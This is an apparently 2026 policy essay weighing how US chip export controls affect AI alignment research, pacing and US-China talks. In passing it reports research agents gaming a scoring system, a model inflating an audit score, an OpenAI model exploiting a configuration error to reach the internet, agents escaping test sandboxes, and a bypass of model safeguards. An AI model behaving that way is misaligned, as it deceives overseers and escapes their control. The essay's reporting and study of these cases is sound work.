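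Safety rules can also protect a lead. Alexander mentions California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased models. Better security makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model and for the model itself to escape. He adds that modest rules could prevent an accident that would lead a panicked government to impose much harsher ones.

### Fear of China as an argument against rules

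If required testing takes days and the American lead over China is measured in months, fear of China is a poor reason to oppose testing. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, shows that American politicians and companies still oppose safety rules for this reason. He calls their view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules until it has an unassailable lead. It relies on the assumptions that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down significantly, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer even without safeguards.

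When he announced a 2025 Senate hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI safety order in January 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban did not become law.

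If a wider lead made people more willing to accept rules, the argument that regulation helps rivals should have been weaker when the American lead was larger. Abiri's own evidence suggests that it was not. At the end of 2023, the best American model scored 17.5 percentage points higher than the best Chinese one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A year later the gap was 0.3 points. In 2023, the technology industry's leading trade group was already warning senators that too much regulation would give authoritarian countries an advantage, and Amodei told Congress that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries.

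Two periods are too few to show that the lead has no effect, and public statements are only weak evidence of what would change a politician's vote. But the argument that the lead must be unassailable gives no reason to accept rules with a lead of 12 or even 24 months, the range that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could achieve.

Some opponents of safety rules don't seem very concerned about America's lead over China. Alexander points to David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, who opposed safety regulation while working to loosen chip controls. Someone who opposed the rules to protect that lead should have wanted to keep the controls, which affect it far more. A wider lead would probably not change the minds of opponents like Sacks, but it could change the minds of people who, like Amodei, say they would accept a slowdown if China could not overtake the US. The effect of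 a lead on regulation therefore depends on which group has more influence in Washington.

Abiri's case against the Regulation Sacrifice has weaknesses too. He argues that a lead lasts only months because Chinese developers quickly match each American model. But American developers keep releasing new models, so they can stay seven months ahead for years even if each model is soon matched. His evidence that regulation can speed up innovation comes mostly from other industries. British financial regulators shortened approvals by 40% for firms that tested products under supervision, and the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included fixed deadlines. These examples show that a well-run review can be fast, but not that it is faster than having no review. He also acknowledges that badly designed rules are expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank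 Act increased American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

Abiri finds a narrower version of the same behaviour in China. In July 2023, nine months after the first chip controls, Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and strict limits on content. He attributes the change partly to a wish to keep up with the United States. If he is right, China relaxed its precautions partly to catch up, as Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for a capable laggard. But he acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and revised rules, and he does not link the change to chip controls in particular.

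## How the controls reach alignment research

Export controls may affect alignment research indirectly, if a wider lead over China persuades American developers to spend more on safety. They can also affect it more directly, by changing how many chips researchers in each country can use. They may have encouraged Chinese companies to release open-weight models, which researchers elsewhere can study, and may make American and Chinese researchers less willing to work together. In June 2026, the US government also used export controls to restrict access to two American models.

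### Where extra American chips go

Chips that China does not buy may give American developers around 10% more compute, but little of it is likely to reach alignment research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) breaks down how the company uses its chips. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This figure covers only one week at one company. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) notes that people in AI safety generally believe Anthropic devotes more of its resources to safety than its rivals do, so other laboratories may use a smaller share.

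Most of the extra chips may not go to a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates that the five developers with the most resources use less than half of the world's AI compute. If the same is true of the extra chips, fewer than 50 in every 100 would go to these companies. Even if the companies used all of those chips for research and gave 6% of them to safety, fewer than three in every 100 extra chips would be used for safety work.

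Safety's share of staff appears similarly small. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3% of the companies' estimated 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the numbers were too low but gave none of their own.

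The extra chips would help safety research much more if developers reserved them for it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute, uses 6 for safety and then gets 10 more. If safety's share stays at 6%, it gets 6.6 units. If all 10 new units go to safety, it gets 16, and capability research still has its original 94.

Without extra chips, a developer can only give safety research more compute by taking it from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers worsens their service but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In one scenario, moving compute from customers to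 safety early on reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so the result is only illustrative. Chips that would have gone to China could have the same benefit without worsening service, if a developer used them for safety research.

Competition makes that choice less likely. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers who didn't work on language models often got too little compute to test their ideas, or none. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account and said long-term research still received most of the company's compute. The complaints were not specifically about alignment research. But the pressure on OpenAI came from Google and Anthropic, so a wider lead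 over China would not have relieved it.

Developers can also use more compute for safety without doing more research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute its models need. Monitoring may prevent accidents, but it competes with alignment research for chips.

Better disclosure would show where extra chips go. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every developer log its computing jobs and publish the totals. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, but it might miss a change in the share of computing used for safety if that share is as small as Anthropic's.

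### Whether alignment research needs more chips

Extra chips help alignment research only if it is short of chips. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that it is mainly short of people, because there are far more promising ideas than researchers to work on them. They built AI agents that look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and report that the agents did better than human researchers. If agents can do this work, more chips could make up for the shortage of researchers.

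The best evidence on this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Anthropic and its research fellows. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix, including deception, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured).

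Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. It then trained a small open-weight model with that method for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again. Another AI model checked the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. The researchers also excluded methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

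For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%.

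The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten problems, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then took seven of these problems and asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method for one of them. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after about six hours of searching on average.

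The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas, while the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it. The study covers only misbehaviour that existing tests can measure. Agents can't improve their scores on problems that nobody has noticed or whose solutions people can't check, and these may be the most dangerous problems. Monitoring also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

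In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours fixing an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5's result is probably inflated, because it had been working to improve its score on the same audit that produced these figures.

The experiments needed few chips. If all 1,601 attempts took the standard half hour, training took about 800 H200-hours, not counting scoring or running the agents. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which could do that much work in about three seconds. At the study's rate of about $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one human researcher earned for eight hours.

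Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to need more compute. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, so one experiment could take much longer than half an hour. They worry that alignment research may then progress more slowly than capability research, which gets quicker feedback.

Whether redirected chips help therefore depends on what limits alignment research. Suppose that AI would become dangerous in two years, that compute doubles every year, and that the controls give American developers 10% more compute throughout. At the rates of progress assumed earlier, AI would become dangerous about three weeks sooner.

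| What limits alignment research | What developers do with the extra chips | Alignment research done in time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Divide them as before | about 3% less |
| Compute | Divide them as before | about 4.5% more |
| Compute | Use them all for safety, starting from a 6% share | about 170% more |

In the last row, the dangerous level does not arrive any sooner, because capability research gets no extra chips. How developers divide the chips matters far more than how many chips the controls redirect. If AI were less than about nine months from the dangerous level, dividing the chips as before would reduce the amount of alignment research done before AI reached that level, even if compute were what limited that research.

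### Safety research in China

The controls leave Chinese laboratories with fewer chips for all their research, including work on safety. Chinese researchers were already publishing relatively little on safety before the controls began in October 2022. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports a Georgetown University count of papers from 2017 to 2021, in which safety accounted for 1% of Chinese AI papers and 5% of American ones. The count used a broad definition of safety and missed work that companies did not publish. Because it ended in 2021, it can't show whether the controls changed anything.

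More recent evidence also suggests that Chinese companies do relatively little alignment research. Few of the leading ones had published safety evaluations by 2025. People generally rank Anthropic first on safety and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba last, but they base this on reputation rather than measurement.

A compute shortage could reduce safety work further, because a project that promises neither revenue nor a more capable model would be an obvious one to cut. However, the Chinese engineers who complained about a lack of compute were describing research in general, and their complaints don't show that safety lost more than other work.

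Some alignment research needs so little compute that the controls should hardly affect it. A Chinese university could train small models like those in Chen and colleagues' main experiments on chips it can already get. Chinese companies would have more trouble getting the agents, which run on Claude, because Anthropic bars them from using it, but they could try the published code with a Chinese model. The controls would most affect research on the largest models, which may be the most useful kind.

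The controls may also have changed which subjects Chinese researchers choose. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that China's output of papers on saving compute rose relative to U.S. output after the 2022 controls. If safety researchers moved to this work, fewer were left to work on alignment. But the study compares numbers of papers rather than their share of each country's AI research, so general growth in Chinese AI research would produce much the same result. It also doesn't count safety papers separately.

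### Chinese models as research material

Researchers outside the large laboratories need open-weight models for much of their work, because someone who can only send questions to a chatbot cannot retrain it or examine the calculations inside it. Two techniques that agents used in the August study require access to the weights. Some agents reduced sycophancy with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it writes an answer. Others made models harder to jailbreak by editing the internal pattern that leads them to refuse a request.

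Chinese companies now supply many of these models, and Jin and colleagues argue that export controls may have encouraged this. A company that fears losing access to American technology has more reason to use models it can run and change on its own computers. To test this, the researchers measured how often developers copied projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in the weeks around four American policy decisions. After those decisions, weekly copies per language-model project rose by 0.143 among developers they classified as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classified as American.

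This is weak evidence that the controls caused the increase. Developers' locations were guessed from the time of day, and all activity before 6 p.m. was counted as Chinese. If the times are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese count includes the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. One of the four decisions was the CHIPS Act, which is mainly a subsidy law. Another, in December 2024, came a few weeks before DeepSeek released V3, which would have attracted developers anyway. China had also been promoting open-source software since 2015 and had endorsed it in its national plan before the chip controls.

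The controls could reduce the supply of open models, since Chinese laboratories short of chips may postpone releases, as Zhipu reportedly did. If these laboratories release fewer or weaker models, outside researchers have less to study.

Researchers do use Chinese models, whatever caused those models to appear. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists mentioned them at broadly similar rates in the titles and abstracts of AI papers. Their count covers AI research in general and misses papers that mention a model only in the main text, such as Chen and colleagues' study. In that study, agents worked on Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-2B model for three of the ten problems. Two larger experiments, in which agents tried to fix all ten problems together, also used Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Zhipu's GLM-4-32B.

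The study also suggests that researchers could often manage without Chinese models. For the other seven problems, the agents used American models from Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Chinese models therefore help by giving researchers more choice, which matters more when American companies offer fewer open models of the size a researcher needs.

Openness also makes misuse easier, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes another part of the joint British and American hacking test, in which Kimi K3 tried to break into a simulated company network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models,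 with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times.

Researchers don't need the most capable open model for every experiment. The August study mostly used models with two to seven billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Small models can therefore provide much of the research benefit with less risk of misuse, though they can't reveal problems that appear only in very capable systems.

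### Contact between researchers

Export controls could also reduce alignment research by making Chinese and American researchers less willing to cooperate. In *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, Zilan Qian argues that Americans who present the controls as part of AI safety harm that cause in China. According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, she describes researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls and assumed these listeners would support it.

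The reply accepts that this happens but attributes it to the researchers' lack of tact and political awareness rather than to the controls. It argues that contact continued under the controls, with some success on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage serious risks. It adds that Chinese developers and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, so they may adopt precautions without Western help.

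Neither side offers data on meetings, joint papers or shared experiments. The most useful evidence may be the admission in the reply that the controls "slightly hindered" cooperation, because it comes from someone who supports the controls. But even if cooperation continues, it might have grown faster without them. Qian also describes the harm from calling the controls a safety measure, and Americans could avoid some of that harm by describing them differently.

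Researchers who lose joint projects can still read each other's papers and use published code. The loss matters more for work that requires trust, such as sharing details of dangerous model behaviour or testing another country's unreleased models. Such work is a small part of alignment research, but it could become much more important if AI in both countries approaches a dangerous level of capability at about the same time.

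### The June 2026 order

The US government interfered most directly with researchers' tools when it restricted access to AI models rather than chips. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

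The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the government exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stricter safeguards. Bloomfield and Gordon put the interruption at 18 days.

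The order probably interrupted some safety work. Before Fable 5's launch, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test its safeguards. Under the order, foreign testers would have needed a licence to continue. Anthropic's foreign employees, who presumably include alignment researchers, lost permission to use their company's newest models for at least two weeks.

However, Woodward and Rogoyski document losses only to businesses and government users, so the harm to outside safety researchers is an inference. That harm was probably small, because the order did not affect older models, including Opus 4.8, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. An outside team could have kept running agents like those in the August study, which used Opus 4.8 for almost all its experiments.

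A longer or broader order could do much more harm. The National Law Review warns that companies may have to keep foreign employees and contractors from using a controlled model even indirectly, for example through software that sends it requests automatically. Multinational research teams that use AI agents would face the same problem. The June order may also make them more cautious about relying on the newest American models. Open-weight models are safer in this respect, because a government can't switch off a copy that a researcher has already downloaded. Controls on American models could therefore push more alignment researchers towards Chinese ones.

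### The routes compared

The table compares these routes with the wider lead that defenders of the controls hope for. "In time" means before AI becomes dangerous.

| Route | Likely effect on alignment research | Evidence | Measure affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips for American developers | Slightly more or slightly less, unless developers reserve the chips for safety | One week's figures from one company, plus rough calculations | Total and amount done in time; share if developers favour safety |
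| Wider American lead over China | More if developers or regulators use it, otherwise little change | Theoretical models and a conditional promise by Anthropic | Share and amount done in time |
| Fewer chips in China | Less, especially on large models | Weak: general complaints about compute and a count of papers that ends in 2021 | Total; share if companies cut safety first |
| Chinese open-weight models | More, if the controls increased their supply | Good that researchers use them, weak that the controls caused their growth | Total |
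| Less contact between researchers | Slightly less | Anecdotes and opinion | Total and amount done in time |
| Controls on American models | Less while access is cut off | Good on the terms of the June order, indirect on its effect on research | Total |

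## The net effect under different pacing conditions

Chip controls can help or hurt alignment research, and the net effect depends largely on pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development. The controls give American developers extra chips, which brings dangerous AI closer. They may also widen the American lead, which leaves more room to slow down, and they may change the chance that the United States and China agree to slow down together.

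### A formula for the trade-off

The formula below is only an illustration. It adds the three effects and gives the change in alignment research done before AI reaches a dangerous level, in months of research at today's rate:

change = −*a* + *c* × *s* × Δ*L* + *c* × *P* × Δ*p*

- *a* is how many months sooner the leading developer reaches the dangerous level because of the controls.
- Δ*L* is the change in its lead, in months.
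- *s* is the share of the lead that it spends on slowing down.
- *c* is the intensity of alignment research during a slowdown, where 1 is today's rate.
- *P* is the length in months of a pause that the two countries might agree on.
- Δ*p* is the change in the probability that they agree on it.

Suppose that *a* = 1, Δ*L* = 4, *c* = 2, *P* = 12 and Δ*p* = −0.05. The first two values are close to the earlier estimates that extra chips bring American AI forward by a few weeks to two months, and that three million H200s would have brought Chinese AI forward by almost four months. The other three are guesses. If the leader spends half of its lead on slowing down, the result is

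−1 + (2 × 0.5 × 4) + (2 × 12 × −0.05) = −1 + 4 − 1.2 = +1.8 months.

If the leader spends none of its lead, the middle term disappears and the result is −2.2 months. If the controls instead shorten the lead by 2 months, a leader that spends half of it has less to spend, and the result is −4.2 months.

The sign of Δ*L* depends on when powerful AI arrives. "Early" means before Chinese factories can make up for the chips the controls keep out, and "late" means after they have more than made up for them. In the chip break-even example, that crossover came anywhere from four to ten years after the controls began, or never. The table uses +4 months for early arrival and −2 months for late.

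| Share of lead spent | Early, no agreement possible | Early, agreement 5 points less likely | Late, agreement 5 points less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 12.5% | 0 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| 27.5% | +1.2 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 50% | +3.0 | +1.8 | −4.2 |
| 100% | +7.0 | +5.8 | −6.2 |

With early arrival and no possible agreement, the controls break even if the leader spends 12.5% of the extra four months, or only about two weeks. If an agreement is possible and the controls make it less likely, the leader has to spend just over a month for the controls to break even.

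The formula assumes that the controls don't change *s*, which may be wrong. Suppose the lead is three months without controls and seven months with them. A leader that spends half of a three-month lead slows down for 1.5 months. If the controls make the race more hostile and the leader then spends only 20% of its seven months, it slows down for 1.4 months, slightly less than it would have without controls.

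### If nobody slows down

When developers use none of their lead and no agreement is possible, only the −*a* term remains, so the controls reduce alignment research by one month. If dangerous AI is two years away, that is about 4% of the research that people would otherwise do before it arrives. If it is fifteen years away, the reduction is less than 1%, and by then lost sales may have slowed American chip development enough to make up for the lost month.

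The risk is larger if AI reaches the dangerous level late, because the leader may no longer be American by then. If the controls eventually gave China more chips than free trade would have, a Chinese developer could reach that level sooner than anyone would have without the controls, and the loss could be much more than a month.

In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research.

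An accident can lead a developer to pause training even when competition is strong. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

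The chip controls didn't cause this pause, because OpenAI stopped after a failure, not because it had a comfortable lead. The pause used only about 5% of a seven-month lead over China. Most of the work went into containing models, which is useful but doesn't make a model more likely to do what its developers intend. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind *c* = 2, that alignment research would double during every slowdown.

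### If one developer slows down

Anthropic voluntarily delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He wrote that no actual or suspected safety incident had prompted it, and that the company first wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

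Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over China, which is close to the lower break-even share in the table, but it is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. If an American rival is level with Anthropic and keeps going, dangerous AI arrives no later than it would have otherwise.

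Since chip controls barely change the gap between American companies, Δ*L* is about zero for a developer that slows down alone. The controls then reduce alignment research by one month, just as they do when nobody slows down. The same holds for late arrival as long as the nearest rival is American. If the nearest rival is Chinese by then and the controls have shortened the lead by two months, a developer that spends half its lead ends up with three months less alignment research.

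There is also little sign that tighter controls caused Anthropic's delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market listing filing on 26 October. The US government did not restrict remote access until three weeks later. Older controls may still have made the decision to delay easier.

The delay provides some evidence about *c*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of capabilities engineers have moved to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. If Anthropic moves 150 people in all, it adds about 40% to Glass.ai's disputed count of 373 safety staff at four American developers. If all four companies did the same, the total would more than double. So *c* = 2 is possible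 in a joint slowdown, but generous, since many of these people will do security or compliance work instead of alignment research.

The real delay may be shorter than six weeks because, according to UA.News, smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of it. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't verify the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a filing to investors carries legal risk. But rivals have less reason to match a delay they can't verify.

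In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic gave up far more of its lead than the break-even share. However, a developer can still use an unreleased model internally to build the next one, so holding back a release may not postpone dangerous AI at all.

A careful developer may not need to lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic tries to show rivals that responsible practices are possible, and that it could also do this from second place. He worries that a company racing towards superintelligence to set an example makes others race faster. If he is right, a wider lead is a poor way to improve safety, because gaining and keeping it speeds up the whole industry.

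### If American developers slow down together

If all the leading American developers slowed down together, only their lead over China would limit the slowdown, so the controls could help most in this case. With early arrival and half of the lead used, the formula gives +3 months if no agreement with China is possible, or +1.8 months if the controls make an agreement less likely. With late arrival, it gives −3 and −4.2 months respectively.

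Developers could avoid part of the late loss by slowing down now, while the lead is still wide, though they might learn less from today's weaker models.

The developers have said they want a joint slowdown. Amodei proposed one in his September essay, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued all four companies. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but argue that an agreement to do so breaks antitrust law, because customers get less for their money. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate such discussions "or at least enable" them. Even if the lawsuit fails, it gives the companies a reason to wait for legislation.

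Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, although the laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. AI leaders renewed their appeals on 30 November. Amodei proposed that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with developers required to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

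Two weeks is also the lower break-even figure. If every American developer adopted a 14-day wait, and each day of waiting delayed dangerous AI by a day, this would roughly make up for the month lost to the controls. But a wait counts as a benefit of the controls only if developers would have refused it with a narrower lead, and Anthropic might well have tried this one anyway.

The longer legal wait would depend more on the lead. If it delayed each new generation of models by its full length, a 60-day wait would use up 28% of a seven-month lead over China, and a 90-day wait would use up 42%. The lead would be gone by the fourth 60-day wait or the third 90-day one. In practice, each wait would use up less of the lead, because researchers could keep working with older models and an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers who learn from American models. Still, a law that applied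 to every generation would be hard to sustain without either a wide lead or Chinese participation. OpenAI's limits could use up the lead even faster, because a developer might need years to prove that its safeguards work.

Some objections would remain even with a wider lead. Ya Libnan quotes David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small developers can't. The same article reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Pressure from these employees could also lead to a slowdown, whatever China does.

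### If the United States and China agree

An agreement with China would remove the main limit on a joint American slowdown. The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but not about pausing its development.

At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the two sides expect to share methods for testing advanced models before release. They are also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

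Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would begin (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The Chinese account is similar, with Xi calling for coordination against AI safety risks and wanting AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

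None of these commitments requires either country to develop AI more slowly. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A 12-month pause therefore still looks unlikely.

The controls can't lower the chance of a pause below zero, which limits how much harm they can do through distrust. If the chance would have been 50% without them, a fall of 5 points leaves it at 45%. If it would have been only 5%, the same fall eliminates it. With *P* = 12 and *c* = 2, each percentage point is worth about a week of alignment research, or three weeks for a three-year pause.

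The November meeting is also limited evidence that new controls need not stop cooperation, because the leaders still met and agreed on something only three days after Washington released the remote access rule. But their promises did not require either side to give up any AI capability, so they are little evidence about whether the two sides would cooperate on a pause. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the chip restrictions among the threats to better relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

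### Leverage against trust

People who want a pause disagree about whether the controls make one more likely. Supporters of the controls argue that Beijing will accept a pause only if it expects to lose the race otherwise. If Washington let China buy all the chips it wanted before negotiations, China could race on equal terms and would have less reason to stop. On this view, Washington should lift the controls only as part of an agreement, just as countries give up weapons under a treaty rather than before one.

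Supporters add that the controls have already harmed US relations with China. China has faced them since 2022, so loosening a few now would give up an advantage for little extra trust. Supporters also see nothing unusual in restricting technology with military uses, since governments restrict satellite parts and fighter aircraft without treating the buyer as an outcast.

Critics reply that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that trust is scarcer. The United States has many other ways to pressure China. Leverage also helps only if Washington wants to use it to get a pause, and the Biden administration did not introduce the controls for that purpose. Trump long opposed even domestic regulation, so KJZZ calls his joint guardrails a new move. The change may make leverage more relevant if the guardrails ever include limits on development.

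Critics also think that loosening the controls would restore some trust. They compare the controls to Trump's tariffs of April 2025. Share prices fell when he announced the tariffs and partly recovered when he withdrew some, even though investors knew he might change his mind again. On this view, never taking a hostile step is best for trust, but reversing one is still better than continuing it. Even after Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, the United States was ready by 2000 to grant China permanent normal trade relations.

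Neither comparison is strong. Investors gain from lower tariffs even if they don't trust the president, so a rise in share prices isn't evidence of restored trust. US-China relations took half a century to go from the Korean War to normal trade, which is far too slow if powerful AI arrives early. Beijing's refusal of the H200 fits the view of the controls' supporters that loosening them wins little trust. But selling chips for a share of the revenue was a commercial offer, and Beijing might respond differently to an offer that was part of a safety agreement.

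A more basic objection is that China will not accept a permanently lower position in AI. Official Chinese history describes the century before 1949 as one of humiliation, when foreign powers exploited a technologically backward country. The government has made catching up a central aim, and China has already caught up in many industries. Its leaders therefore have little reason to sign a pause that preserves an American lead, just as American leaders would refuse one that preserved a Chinese lead. If this is right, the realistic outcomes are that the countries agree on the same ceiling for both, or that they continue to race with a few common rules, such as limits on autonomous weapons. The military agreement in November is one such rule.

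An equal ceiling would require the United States to stop and let China catch up, or to cut back to China's level. The controls could make this harder because they anger Beijing and increase the lead that Washington would have to give up. Critics point out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals only after the Soviets had largely caught up. The two countries did ban nuclear tests above ground in 1963, when the Americans had several times as many warheads. But that treaty let the Soviets keep building more, so it isn't an example of a country agreeing to stay behind permanently.

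The size of the lead also affects how much an equal ceiling would add. If American developers are seven months ahead and stop for a year at their present level, Chinese developers would spend roughly the first seven months catching up. The Americans would need China's agreement only for the last five months, when Chinese developers could otherwise overtake them. With an 11-month lead, they would need it for only one month. A wide lead can therefore partly replace an agreement. In practice, though, few American leaders would let the whole lead disappear without knowing that China would stop at the ceiling too.

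### Turning chips into an offer

Controls give the United States leverage only if China can get something by cooperating. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check whether each country regulates its most advanced AI properly, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. China would then have a reason to adopt safety rules and let inspectors verify them.

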